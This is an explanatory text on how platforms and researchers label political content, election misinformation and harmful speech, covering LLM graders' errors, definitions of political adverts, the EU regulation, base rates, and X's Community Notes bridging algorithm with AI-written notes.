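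A highly accurate grader can still lead to a false conclusion if its errors fall more heavily on one group. Suppose a social network compares 1,000 posts by younger users with 1,000 by older users, and each group has 50 violations. A grader flags all 100 violations, but also wrongly flags 10 acceptable posts by younger users and 38 by older ones, perhaps because it misinterprets an old-fashioned turn of phrase. It is right about 97.6% of the posts, but it reports 60 violations for younger users and 88 for older ones, a statistically significant difference even though the true counts are equal. The same can happen when graders score chatbots for political bias, if they misjudge one side more often than the other.

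A researcher who wants a particular result can usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination missed it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%. Restricting the choice to the seven best models still allowed false differences in about 70% of cases. A reader who sees only the published combination can't tell how many others the researcher tried.

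Following general advice on prompting did little to prevent errors. Whether a prompt was detailed or brief, or included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that the researchers' statistical model explained, and the model explained only 15% of the total variation. A single rewording can still change many labels, but no style of prompt reliably prevented errors. Changing the definitions can separately change the labels, as Mamaev's experiments on protests showed.

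Some of these errors would occur without any language model. If a difference is barely significant in one batch of human labels, a second batch might well miss it, and the risk was highest near the threshold for significance. The researchers also removed items on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as free of error, although many tasks had only one annotator per item. So "wrong" here means "different from the human labels". The models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, though the gains were already shrinking within the test. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered one model family's risk only from 37% to 32%.

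With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added model labels without correcting for their errors. But a small sample misses many real differences. Statistical corrections that combine both kinds of label also kept false positives low, but raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they tried.

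A developer who relies on written principles also needs a human check. One inexpensive method is to have several models grade the same replies and send those they disagree on to the people who wrote the principles. Zhang and colleagues found that such disagreements often expose a contradiction or a gap. This method would miss errors that all the graders share, such as approving a reply that gives the wrong closing time for Ward 5, so people also need to label a random sample of the replies on which the graders agree.

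## Deciding which content counts as political

Before an annotator or model grader can apply a rule about political content, someone has to define "political". Suppose the network sells advertising and requires every political advert to name whoever paid for it. If someone pays to promote the Ward 5 post, which names no party, candidate or policy, the network has to decide whether the post is political.

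A definition of political content that suits a filter may be too broad for a ban, because mistakes do more harm under a ban. LinkedIn introduced a setting that hides political posts from users who don't want them, so a post wrongly labelled political loses some readers. Twitter announced in 2019 that it would ban political adverts, and the same mistake there kept an advert from running at all.

### Four kinds of definition

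A definition of political content can depend on a message's speaker, topic, purpose or effect. The Ward 5 post and three invented adverts illustrate the differences. A union writes "Care workers deserve £15 an hour. Join us." A climate charity writes "Floods are getting worse. Give £10 to protect a village." A newspaper promotes its report "Mayor's lead narrows after voting-machine fault".

| | By actor | By subject | By purpose | By effect |
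|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union's wage advert | no, unless a party controls the union | yes, the economy | no if it seeks members, yes if it seeks a new wage law | unknown |
| Charity's appeal | no | yes, the environment | no, if it only seeks money | probably not |
| News report | no | yes, an election | no, if it is meant to inform | quite possibly |
| Ward 5 post | no, unless a campaign wrote it | yes, an election | yes, if the author is serious | unknown |

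A definition by actor is the easiest to apply, because annotators mainly need a list of parties, candidates and officials. But it covers some adverts that hardly seem political, such as one quoted in *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads* (Sosnovik and Goga, 2021) that introduces a US senator as "a big fan of dogs, donuts, and Minnesotans". This definition also misses campaigning by outsiders, such as an advert by the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's urging Floridians to vote for restoring voting rights to 1.4 million people.

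A definition by subject covers the ice-cream advert, but someone has to choose the subjects. Facebook's list of social issues included the economy, health, education and environmental politics. French transparency rules are broader still and, according to *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025), apply to paid content on any matter of general interest during election periods. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) reports that legal rules led Twitter to ban campaign and issue adverts in France.

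A definition based on purpose distinguishes a union seeking members from one seeking a minimum-wage law, but annotators can't observe purpose and have to infer it from the wording, timing and sponsor. A definition based on effect is even harder to apply, because nobody knows how an advert will affect voters when the network has to classify it. Under that definition, the Ward 5 post would not count as political if only people who had already voted saw it.

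Platforms combine these approaches. In Sosnovik and Goga's comparison, the definitions used by Facebook, Google, Twitter and TikTok all covered politicians and elections, but only Facebook's and TikTok's explicitly covered social issues. Twitter's definition included any advert that referred to legislation, so it took in some adverts about social issues too. The climate charity could have run its flood appeal on Twitter, but not a version that mentioned a climate bill.

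The definition of political content can also change a study's findings. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, recorded what Twitter showed 18 automated accounts around the US elections of November 2022. For accounts that mostly followed left-leaning users, posts matching a set of election keywords made up 30.5% of the chronological feed and 24.9% of the algorithmic feed. But all groups of accounts saw more posts by politicians in the algorithmic feed, 5.4% on average compared with 2.9% in the chronological feed. So the algorithm showed left-leaning accounts less political content if that means posts about the election, but more if it means posts by politicians.

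### Crowd workers and posts from a Russian campaign

Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, tested how well crowd workers recognise political posts. They used tweets from accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that tried to influence US politics. Some accounts targeted liberals, some targeted conservatives and some shared news. The researchers falsely told workers in the United States that they were moderating a real website that banned political content. One group answered only the question "Is this political?" and the other applied Twitter's policy on political content. Together they labelled 1,149 posts.

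| Type of account | Accuracy with the bare question | Accuracy with Twitter's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting liberals | 69% | 73% |
| Sharing news | 78% | 76% |
| Targeting conservatives | 83% | 84% |

Twitter's policy made little difference, although there was weak evidence that it helped with posts from liberal-targeting accounts. A worker's own party affiliation had no significant effect on accuracy.

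Two experts on the research team supplied the ground truth, using one definition from research on political communication. They agreed on 76% of a first batch and, after discussing their differences, on 91% of a second. Each then labelled half of the remaining posts alone. Because the ground truth followed the experts' definition, workers who applied Twitter's policy correctly would have been marked wrong wherever the two differed. One tweet was about the comedian Kathy Griffin praising the "activism" of Colin Kaepernick, an American football player known for protesting against racism. The experts classed it as non-political, but a worker who called it political was not obviously mistaken.

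The experts' definition may also explain part of the gap between types of account. The experts considered only about 12% of the posts from liberal-targeting accounts political, compared with about half of the posts from the other accounts. If the labelled posts resembled the whole collection, workers who missed every political post from the liberal-targeting accounts would have had an error rate of about 12% for those accounts. The actual rate was 27% to 31%, so more than half of the errors were posts that workers called political and the experts did not. Under a real ban, the website would have removed these posts. The workers may have been biased against them, or they may have had a broader idea of politics than the experts, for instance one that includes most posts about race and policing.

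### Combining answers from mixed teams

Thebault-Spieker and colleagues assigned each post to a team of three workers, though some teams had only two left after the researchers excluded participants. They compared majority voting with a *one-yes rule*, which accepts a label if at least one team member chooses it. Under the one-yes rule, teams that mixed Democrats, Republicans or people of other affiliations had more than twice the odds of a correct label as teams with a single affiliation. The probability of a correct label rose by less than the odds did. For a post from a news-sharing account and the bare question, the researchers' model implies a probability of 83% for a team with one affiliation and 92% for a mixed team.

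Some of that advantage may come from team size, which the model doesn't account for. A team of three is more likely than a team of two to include people with different affiliations.

The reported precision and recall raise a larger doubt. Any post that most of a team calls political also has at least one "yes", so the one-yes rule should find at least as many political posts as a majority vote, and it should produce more false positives. Suppose that 38% of posts are political, as in the full collection, and that each of three workers independently recognises 70% of those and wrongly flags 15% of the others. The table compares the results expected under these assumptions with those reported for the bare question.

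| Rule | Expected precision | Reported precision | Expected recall | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker alone | 74% | 73% | 70% | 69% |
| Majority vote | 89% | 75% | 78% | 41% |
| One yes | 61% | 88% | 97% | 41% |

The one-yes rule raised precision and lowered recall, the reverse of its usual effect. This may be because the researchers calculated both figures for the label "non-political". Since a single "yes" makes a post political, a post counts as non-political only when the whole team labels it that way, which would raise precision and lower recall for that label. The 60% precision they give for a coin-flip baseline also suggests this, because a coin flip's precision equals the share of posts in the category, which was 62% for non-political posts and 38% for political ones.

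That explanation doesn't account for the majority vote's low recall or fit the one-yes rule's reported accuracy, which ranged from 81% to 92% with the bare question. If 38% of posts are political and a rule finds only 41% of them, it gets at least 22% of all posts wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 78%. If the 41% refers to non-political posts instead, the maximum is 63%.

The number of participants doesn't add up either. The researchers hired 627 workers. They excluded 190 who did not consent once they knew about the deception, 43 who answered repeated posts inconsistently, and 113 who gave an unusual combination of orientation and party, such as conservative and Democrat. That leaves 281 people, but the paper reports 468. These results are too uncertain to establish that mixed teams label political content better, though they may well do so. The differences between types of account are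 more reliable because they come from individual answers.

### Volunteers, advertisers and social issues

Facebook required advertisers to declare political adverts, which lets researchers compare the advertisers' view with other people's. Sosnovik and Goga analysed about 54,600 adverts that US volunteers had seen on Facebook between 2018 and 2020. At least three volunteers voted, without instructions, on whether each advert was political, and they disagreed on half of the adverts. Disagreement would be much rarer among adverts in general, because the collection left out those that neither the advertiser nor any volunteer had called political.

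The volunteers disagreed mainly about social issues. When the researchers paid other people to identify the topics of a sample of adverts, most of those that volunteers had unanimously called political concerned a politician or party, while most of those that only a minority had called political concerned a social issue. Volunteers could also judge adverts from the same charity differently. All of them considered an advert political when it came from USA for UNHCR, a refugee charity, and asked whether America should "turn away from this child", but only a third thought the same of the charity's appeal for people fleeing in Syria.

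Advertisers had declared as political 74% of the adverts that only a minority of volunteers called political. Advertisers know more about their own aims than volunteers do, but they may declare an advert political to stop Facebook from taking it down. One declared advert promised to "introduce you to the future of your arugula", and no volunteer thought it was political.

Sosnovik and Goga then trained four simple classifiers with the same non-political examples but different political ones. Each was at least 95% accurate on the kind of examples it had learned from, and all of them flagged at least 94% of the adverts that volunteers unanimously called political. They differed on the disputed adverts. The classifier trained on unanimous examples flagged 67% of those that only a minority of volunteers called political, while one trained on examples with majority support flagged 89%. A developer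 who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference.

### Facebook's detection errors

Facebook also searched for political adverts that their sponsors had not declared. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, followed 33.8 million adverts from 215,030 pages between July 2020 and February 2021. In that period, Facebook flagged about 72,700 undeclared adverts as political after they had started running. The researchers estimate that 55% of these were not political, and that Facebook missed another 117,000 adverts from clearly political advertisers. That gives a precision of 45% and a recall of 22%.

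The 45% precision figure depends on how one counts disputed adverts. Three of the researchers labelled 300 flagged adverts from the United States, following Facebook's definition as closely as they could. They judged 65 political and 166 non-political, and could not agree on the other 69. Precision is 45% if all of the disputed adverts count as correctly flagged, but only 22% if none do. Many of the disputes were about whether an advert on a social issue sought to influence public opinion, which Facebook's definition required. Others were about incidental references to politics, such as a candidate's sign in the yard of a house for sale.

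A clearer definition would not have prevented many of the obvious mistakes. Of the 300 flagged adverts, 73 were for ordinary commercial products or services. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Las Vegas car dealer's advert with the line "Shopping for a new car?"

The recall figure depends on defining political adverts by who placed them. Le Pochat and colleagues counted every undeclared advert from a clearly political page, whatever its subject, because Facebook's rules required such pages to declare all their adverts. They did not count missed adverts about social issues from other pages, so the true recall may have been lower. In some countries, the rate of missed adverts from clearly political pages was up to 53 times the US rate. The results are more than five years old, so they are weak evidence of how accurate Meta's software is today.

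### The European Union's definition

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) contains what Max van Drunen describes as the first definition of political advertising in EU law. A message can qualify in either of two ways:

- **Actor:** it comes from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or someone publishes it for or on behalf of one, unless it is purely private or purely commercial.
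- **Influence:** it is "liable and designed" to influence an election or referendum, voting behaviour, or a legislative or regulatory process.

The influence test combines purpose ("designed") with likely effect ("liable"), so nobody has to wait to find out whether an advert changes votes. Neither test uses a list of subjects, so the union's advert would probably not count unless the union was connected to a party or the advert campaigned for something like a new wage law. The charity's flood appeal would probably become political if it asked readers to support a climate bill.

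EACA's *Political Advertising Regulation* (2025), a guide for advertising agencies, describes exclusions for editorial content and personal views. The news report would normally be exempt, but the payment to promote it makes its exemption less clear. The original Ward 5 post is not a political advert because it is an unpaid personal opinion. If a campaign group paid to promote it, the influence test would probably apply, because "don't bother turning up" is an attempt to influence voting behaviour.

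Other cases are less certain. Euronews (2025) reported that the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, had asked whether a broadcaster's own adverts encouraging greener behaviour could count as political. Eva Simon, writing for the civil liberties group Liberties, objected that the rules' vague wording could cover advocacy campaigns and civic discussions. The European Commission published guidelines on 8 October 2025, two days before most of the rules took effect. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the guidelines include practical examples and questions for deciding whether an activity qualifies, but it still sees a particular risk for organisations that have not thought of themselves as political advertisers.

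### Meta's and Google's response

The regulation allows political adverts as long as they carry a label and disclose details such as who paid and how much. It also restricts how sponsors can target them. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying such adverts in the EU, and its policy page, *European Union (EU) political advertising*, uses the regulation's definition to describe what Google does not accept. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would stop accepting political, electoral and social issue adverts in the EU that October, citing legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying.

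Both companies still have to identify political adverts to refuse them, and a false positive now does more harm. If a platform that accepts political adverts wrongly classifies the charity's appeal as political, the charity has to add a label and some information, but if Google or Meta makes the same mistake, the appeal doesn't run. Meta's ban is also broader than the regulation's definition because it extends to social issues. Meta could therefore refuse the union's advert even if the law doesn't treat it as political and Google accepts it.

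The regulation remains in force in late 2026, and neither company seems to have reversed its decision. The European Commission says the regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, and the Dutch parliamentary election later that month was its first national test. Outsiders will find it hard to check how accurately Google and Meta apply their bans. Le Pochat and colleagues had to leave out adverts that Facebook rejected before they ran, because these never appeared in its public archive.

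## Labelling election claims and political speech as false or harmful

After a social network has classified the Ward 5 post as political, it still has to decide whether anything is wrong with the post. Many datasets and platform rules use the label "misinformation" for problematic posts. An annotator who chooses that label might mean that the post is false, that it misleads readers, that its author meant to deceive, that it will harm voting or that the network should restrict it.

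### Five judgements in one label

Three more invented posts show how these judgements come apart:

- Satire: "Ward 5 replaces voting machines with a coin. Officials promise faster results."
- A prediction: "The mayor will lose Ward 5 by 20 points tomorrow."
- A disputed statistic: "One in ten Ward 5 ballots was thrown out last year." Suppose that officials rejected 400 of 4,000 postal ballots and none of the 16,000 ballots cast in person.

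| | False? | Misleading? | Meant to deceive? | Harmful to voting? | Restrict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward 5 post | depends on the machines | yes, if it turns one old fault into a habit | unknown | yes, if residents believe it | disputed |
| Satire | yes, literally | only for readers who miss the joke | no | hardly | no |
| Prediction | nobody knows yet | yes, if readers assume a poll supports it | yes, if the author expects a close race | possibly, if supporters give up | probably not |
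| Statistic | no for postal ballots (10%), yes for all ballots (2%) | yes, for people who vote in person | unknown | possibly | a note may be enough |

Evidence can settle whether a claim is false if the claim is precise enough. Two careful annotators could agree on all the facts and still give the same statistic opposite labels.

Whether a post misleads depends on what readers conclude from it. "Officials rejected 400 Ward 5 ballots last year" is accurate, but it would mislead most readers if officials later accepted 390 of them after the voters added a missing signature. A social network could check for this by asking readers what they took the post to mean.

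Intention is as hard to label here as purpose is for adverts, because the person who invented the Ward 5 story and a neighbour who reposts it in good faith publish the same words. Researchers often call any false claim *misinformation*, whatever its author believes, and call it *disinformation* if the author knows it is false.

The harm a post does depends on how it circulates as well as how it is worded. Corbeil and Ferentinos (2026) argue in *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms* that the same misleading claim behaves differently in a recommended video feed, a network of friends and a private messaging service. If they are right, annotators who see only the text can't label how much harm a post will do.

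A classifier also learns the wrong thing from a merged label. If annotators mark the coin joke as misinformation because it is literally false, the classifier learns to flag jokes. If they leave it unmarked because it is harmless, the classifier learns that some false statements about voting machines are fine, but not why. Separate labels avoid this, but Balagopalan's group found that a verdict computed from them may be stricter than the one people would give directly.

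### When false posts are rare

Even with perfect labels, a classifier can make more wrong accusations than right ones. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 posts are false. A classifier has 95% *sensitivity* (another name for recall, so it flags 95% of the false posts) and 95% *specificity* (it leaves 95% of the other posts alone). It then flags

- 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500 false posts, and
- 0.05 × 990,000 = 49,500 posts that aren't false.

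Its precision is 9,500 / 59,000, or about 16%. About five in six of its flags are wrong because posts that should not be flagged outnumber those that should by 99 to 1.

The same classifier would be right in 95% of its flags if half the posts in a laboratory test set were false. If false posts rose from 1% to 5% on election day, precision would rise to 50% without any change to the model. To reach 50% precision while only 1% of posts are false, the developers would have to raise specificity to about 99%.

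Human reviewers can remove many of the errors. If they also judged 95% of each kind of post correctly, and their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they would uphold 9,025 correct flags and 2,475 wrong ones, a precision of 78%. But a hurried reviewer may misread the same quotations that the classifier mislabels. Reviewing 59,000 posts at half a minute each would take about 490 hours, and half a minute is too short to find out much about a claim like the one about the machines in Ward 5.

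### Errors close to a vote

A social network that wrongly removes a post about football can restore it a week later with little harm done. But if it removes an accurate warning about a faulty voting machine at noon on election day and restores it the next morning, the warning is useless. Leaving up a false post can be just as irreversible, because anyone who stayed home because of it can't vote after the polls close or be included in a recount.

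Corrections take time too. On X, volunteers called contributors write and rate corrections known as Community Notes, and computer programs can now write them as well. The programs find posts through feeds that X compiles from signs that users want a note. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median post took 185 minutes to reach the largest feed and 604 minutes to reach the smallest, which requires the most requests. With these delays, if someone published the Ward 5 post at nine in the morning, it would reach the largest feed just after noon and the smallest just after seven in the evening, less than an hour before the polls close. Contributors would still have to rate any note a program wrote. However, a tenth of the posts in the largest feed arrived within nine minutes, and human writers don't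 have to wait for the feeds.

Automatic removal is quicker, but in the example above the network would remove 5.2 acceptable posts for every false one. As with the error-cost threshold, this is justified only if leaving up a false post is more than 5.2 times as bad as removing an acceptable one.

People who give more weight to free speech can point out that citizens most need to criticise officials during an election, and that a private company would be deciding what voters may read. Those more worried about misled voters can reply that the author of a removed post can usually make the point again in other words, while someone who goes to the wrong polling station may lose their vote.

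The balance seems to depend on the claim. Anyone can check a polling place's closing time against an official source, and banning false closing times suppresses nobody's opinion, so a strict rule makes sense. An allegation about faulty voting machines may take weeks to investigate and may turn out to be right. Attaching the officials' response to the post, or slowing its spread while someone checks, does less damage than removing it if the network is wrong.

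### Fact-checkers and politically balanced crowds

Professional fact-checkers choose a claim, look for primary evidence, often contact whoever made the claim, and publish a verdict with reasons. For the Ward 5 post, they might ask the election office for the machines' maintenance records. The process is slow, and some people distrust fact-checkers because they suspect a liberal bias.

Jennifer Allen and colleagues tested a cheaper source of labels in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021). They used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, while 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk read only the headlines and opening sentences. The average ratings of small groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well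 as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another.

The crowd's result is impressive for people who did no research, but the fact-checkers' own ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.6, so the crowd had a modest standard to match. People who judge from a headline presumably rely on how plausible it sounds, which works badly for false claims that sound plausible. For example, hardly anyone outside Ward 5 could tell from a headline whether a machine there had misrecorded votes.

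The size of a balanced group also matters. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, Stanley, Datta and colleagues (2026) asked one Democrat, one Republican and one Independent to label each of 2,000 YouTube comments for regret about COVID-19 vaccination, and kept the majority label. When the Democrat and the Republican on such a panel disagree, the Independent decides the label.

Enforcement can fall more heavily on one political side even when the annotators are politically balanced. Mosleh and colleagues, in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US presidential election. Twitter's later suspension rate was about 4.4 times as high for users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag as for users who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had also shared many more links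 to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups or groups of only Republicans judged the sites' quality.

A neutral classifier can flag one party's posts more often if that party's supporters post more false claims. Suppose that supporters of two parties each write 10,000 posts, of which 400 from the first party and 100 from the second are false. With 95% sensitivity and specificity for both, the classifier flags 860 posts from the first party (380 correctly) and 590 from the second (95 correctly). Yet it wrongly flags 5% of each party's acceptable posts. Comparing those error rates is a better test of bias than comparing totals. Mosleh and colleagues show that suspensions can be unequal without bias, but this doesn't rule out that a platform is also biased.

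### How Community Notes chooses what to show

X uses neither experts nor a fixed panel. Any contributor can propose a note under a post, and other contributors rate it. A simple majority decided which notes appeared until 28 February 2022, when the platform, then called Twitter, switched to a *bridging* algorithm. It favours notes that people with different viewpoints rate as helpful, and it works as follows:

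1. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.
2. The algorithm searches for the numbers that best predict all the ratings with this formula, in which u is a contributor and n is a note:

   predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

3. The number μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient the contributor is. The product f_u × f_n captures how well the note suits the contributor's viewpoint.
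4. What remains is i_n, the note's helpfulness after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. This is its score.
5. X shows the note to everyone if the score passes a threshold.

The algorithm gives similar values of f_u to people who tend to rate the same notes in the same way, without using any information about who is left-wing or right-wing. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that, in practice, negative values correspond to left-leaning contributors and positive values to right-leaning ones.

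Suppose that 80 left-leaning contributors (f_u = −1) and 20 right-leaning ones (f_u = +1) rate two notes about Ward 5. Let μ be 0.3 and assume that everyone is equally lenient, so i_u is zero. All 80 on the left call note A helpful, and all 20 on the right call it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings when

0.3 + i_A − f_A = 1 and 0.3 + i_A + f_A = 0,

which gives f_A = −0.5 and a score i_A of 0.2. Note B wins over 75% of each side, so f_B is zero and its score is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. With a threshold of 0.40, X would show B and not A, although A has more support overall (80% against 75%).

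The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero so that a few ratings don't produce an extreme score. Li and Bakker explain that this pull stays constant while the influence of the ratings grows with their number. In a simplified version, a note with n ratings keeps n / (n + 5) of its score. Note B would then score 0.30 after ten ratings and 0.43 after 100, so X would show it only once enough people had rated it.

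X records each contributor's viewpoint as a single number, so some agreement between contributors may be less broad than it looks. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses only one dimension "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more as its data grow. If people on the left and right who all distrust election officials agree on a note, the algorithm could count this as agreement between opponents, even though they share the belief that matters most for Ward 5.

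X doesn't show an accurate correction if one side refuses to accept it. This rule protects readers from partisan notes, but it also lets a large enough group block a correction by sincerely believing the false claim.

### Evaluations of the algorithm and of notes written by AI

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares notes and ratings from the eight months before the switch to bridging with those from the seven months after it, and attributes a fall in polarisation to the new algorithm. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began four days before the switch, so the subjects of the notes probably changed at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of that change from the effect of the algorithm.

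*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) tests a two-stage version of the algorithm on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024. The two-stage version predicted the following week's ratings with a mean error 5.7% lower than the standard version's. This is evidence that the formula can be improved, but predicting contributors' ratings more accurately doesn't necessarily help identify which notes are accurate.

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Li and Bakker, who are independent of X, ran their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. X told contributors which notes came from AI.

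X showed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones. But AI writers could access posts only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes). Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only contributors who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher on average (0.21 against 0.18), though the shares of AI and human notes that would have appeared did not differ significantly.

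The AI notes' advantage in individual ratings varied with contributors' politics. One of Li and Bakker's models estimates it at about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning contributors, but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Contributors' comments suggest that they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced. The ratings and comments measure approval, and Li and Bakker did not use them to establish whether the notes were true.

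Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, describe a much larger operation. In June 2026, their own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed. They report that AI writers have helped increase the number of notes shown per day by 86%. Among posts showing a note, 42% had no proposal from a human writer, and 30% had none from an AI.

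Their writer learns from past ratings which notes contributors will approve. One model predicts which posts will get a successful note and skips most of the rest, passing only 17% of posts in the largest feed. Another deletes proposed notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after three ratings. This saves the contributors' time, but it could steer the program away from claims that divide them. If half the contributors believed the Ward 5 story, a correction would be unlikely to win over both sides, and the program might never propose one.

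According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), X introduced Collaborative Notes in February 2026. The language model Grok drafts a note, and contributors improve it through ratings and written suggestions.

Notes seem to reduce the spread of misleading posts once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite Slaughter and colleagues, who found that reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note. They also cite Matthew Allen and colleagues, who judged 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Note writers can often check vaccine claims against an established scientific literature, but they have no such literature for a new allegation about one ward's voting machines.

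### A benchmark of harmful election content

Testing classifiers on election posts requires labels that don't depend on which notes won approval. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) collected 97,696 posts from X that contained both "election" and "2024". Six language models labelled every post for five categories, and a post could belong to several. Three crowd workers from a pool of 34 labelled each post in a random sample of 1,000, using the same definitions.

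In the table, agreement is the average Cohen's kappa (corrected for chance, like Fleiss' kappa) between two people or two models. The last column gives the average recall of majority votes among three models, with the majority vote of three workers as ground truth.

| Category | Agreement between people | Agreement between models | Models' recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 81% |
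| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 64% |
| Sensationalism | 0.23 | 0.60 | 62% |
| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 85% |
| Satire | 0.16 | 0.53 | 49% |

Two workers gave the same answer about satire 92% of the time, but kappa was low because most of their agreement was that ordinary posts weren't satire. Wang and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 for human agreement, but that figure comes from the most consistent set of workers in each category.

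The models may agree so often partly because they make the same mistakes. Their recall for speculation is high partly because they used the label so often, with individual models giving it to between 33% and 59% of posts. The kappa between the models' majority votes and the workers' was only 0.31 for speculation.

The categories again merge separate judgements. Wang and colleagues report that about 60% of the posts received at least one label and conclude that potentially harmful content is widespread. But satire is one of the labels, and the definition of speculation requires the annotator to judge whether an unverified claim circulates "for political advantage". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no category records whether a post is false. There is also no category for whether a post discourages voting. The Ward 5 post might count as conspiracy or speculation because of its claim about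 the machines, but "don't bother turning up" has no category of its own.

Workers further to the right applied the label "hate speech" somewhat more often and "speculation" slightly less often. But only three of the workers were Republicans, and the statistical tests treated about 3,000 sets of answers as independent even though they came from 34 people. Maurer's team showed with other datasets that in such cases a few people's habits can look like a difference between groups.

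Other election research uses "harmful" to mean abusive. In *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's moderation model on 726,566 posts from the weeks around the 2024 election. The model flagged 15.2% of them for content such as harassment, hate or violence. This kind of test would probably miss a politely worded lie about when the polls close, and it might flag an angry but accurate complaint about the queue.

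### Who counts as a minority

Rules on harmful political speech often protect minorities, so annotators must know who counts as a minority. *Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation* (Udupa, Maronikolakis and colleagues, 2022) describes the AI4Dignity project, in which fact-checkers from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya gathered over 20,000 passages from social media. They sorted the passages into *derogatory* speech, which is demeaning but can stay up, *exclusionary* speech, which shuts out a group, and *dangerous* speech, which carries an imminent risk of violence.

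An Indian fact-checker pointed out that right-wing supporters are a numerical minority in the state of Kerala, where members of the communist party often attack them online. The researchers said those attacks should not count as exclusionary speech against a minority. They replied that a group doesn't deserve protection "simply because they are a minority in a specific region", and that the right-wing groups themselves spread dehumanising language.

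That policy may be sensible, but it replaces a headcount with a judgement about which groups deserve protection. It also makes the label for attacks on these people depend on what some of them say about others. An annotator who took "minority" literally would have chosen a different label in Kerala than in a state where the same group is a majority.

The Kenyan fact-checkers had the opposite difficulty. Much of the extreme speech in Kenya concerned the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, both large ethnic groups, so "ethnic minorities" was the wrong category. The researchers added "large ethnic groups" to the list of targets and had over half of the Kenyan passages labelled again. The fact-checkers also objected to treating politicians as individuals, because an attack on a candidate can be an attack on the ethnic group the candidate represents.

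Two fact-checkers from the same country often assigned the same passage to different types of speech, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, even though they agreed that all the passages were extreme. Local knowledge therefore helped to improve the categories but did not produce consistent labels. Agreement on the type of speech would still not have settled the penalty for exclusionary speech, which Udupa and colleagues describe as reduced visibility in one part of the paper and removal in another.

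### What platforms did for the 2026 US midterms

Before the vote on 3 November 2026, X said its rules covered misleading claims about how, when and where to vote, and attempts to discourage or intimidate voters. According to the Romanian news report *X a suspendat mii de conturi înaintea alegerilor din SUA*, users could flag election posts under "civic integrity" and request a Community Note, while X could add its own label in urgent cases. X also announced that it had suspended 13,000 accounts it linked to influence operations from Iran, Russia and China. The Ward 5 post would fall under the rule on discouraging voters, whether or not the machines work.

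Meta's rules were narrower. It banned false information about the date, place and rules of voting but did little to moderate political commentary, according to *Експерти попередили про ШІ-дезінформацію перед виборами у США*, a UA.News summary of a Guardian report. On that description, Meta would remove a false closing time but might leave the Ward 5 post up. Meta had already ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and introduced its own version of Community Notes. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) adds that Meta had an election operations centre and said it directed people searching for election information to government websites.

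In 2023, YouTube stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in past US presidential elections, according to the same UA.News summary. *TikTok outlines US election preparations* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok opened an election centre with official information and a "mission control" centre to respond to threats. TikTok also promised closer monitoring of false information, misleading AI-generated content and coordinated influence operations, and extra protection for elected officials' accounts.

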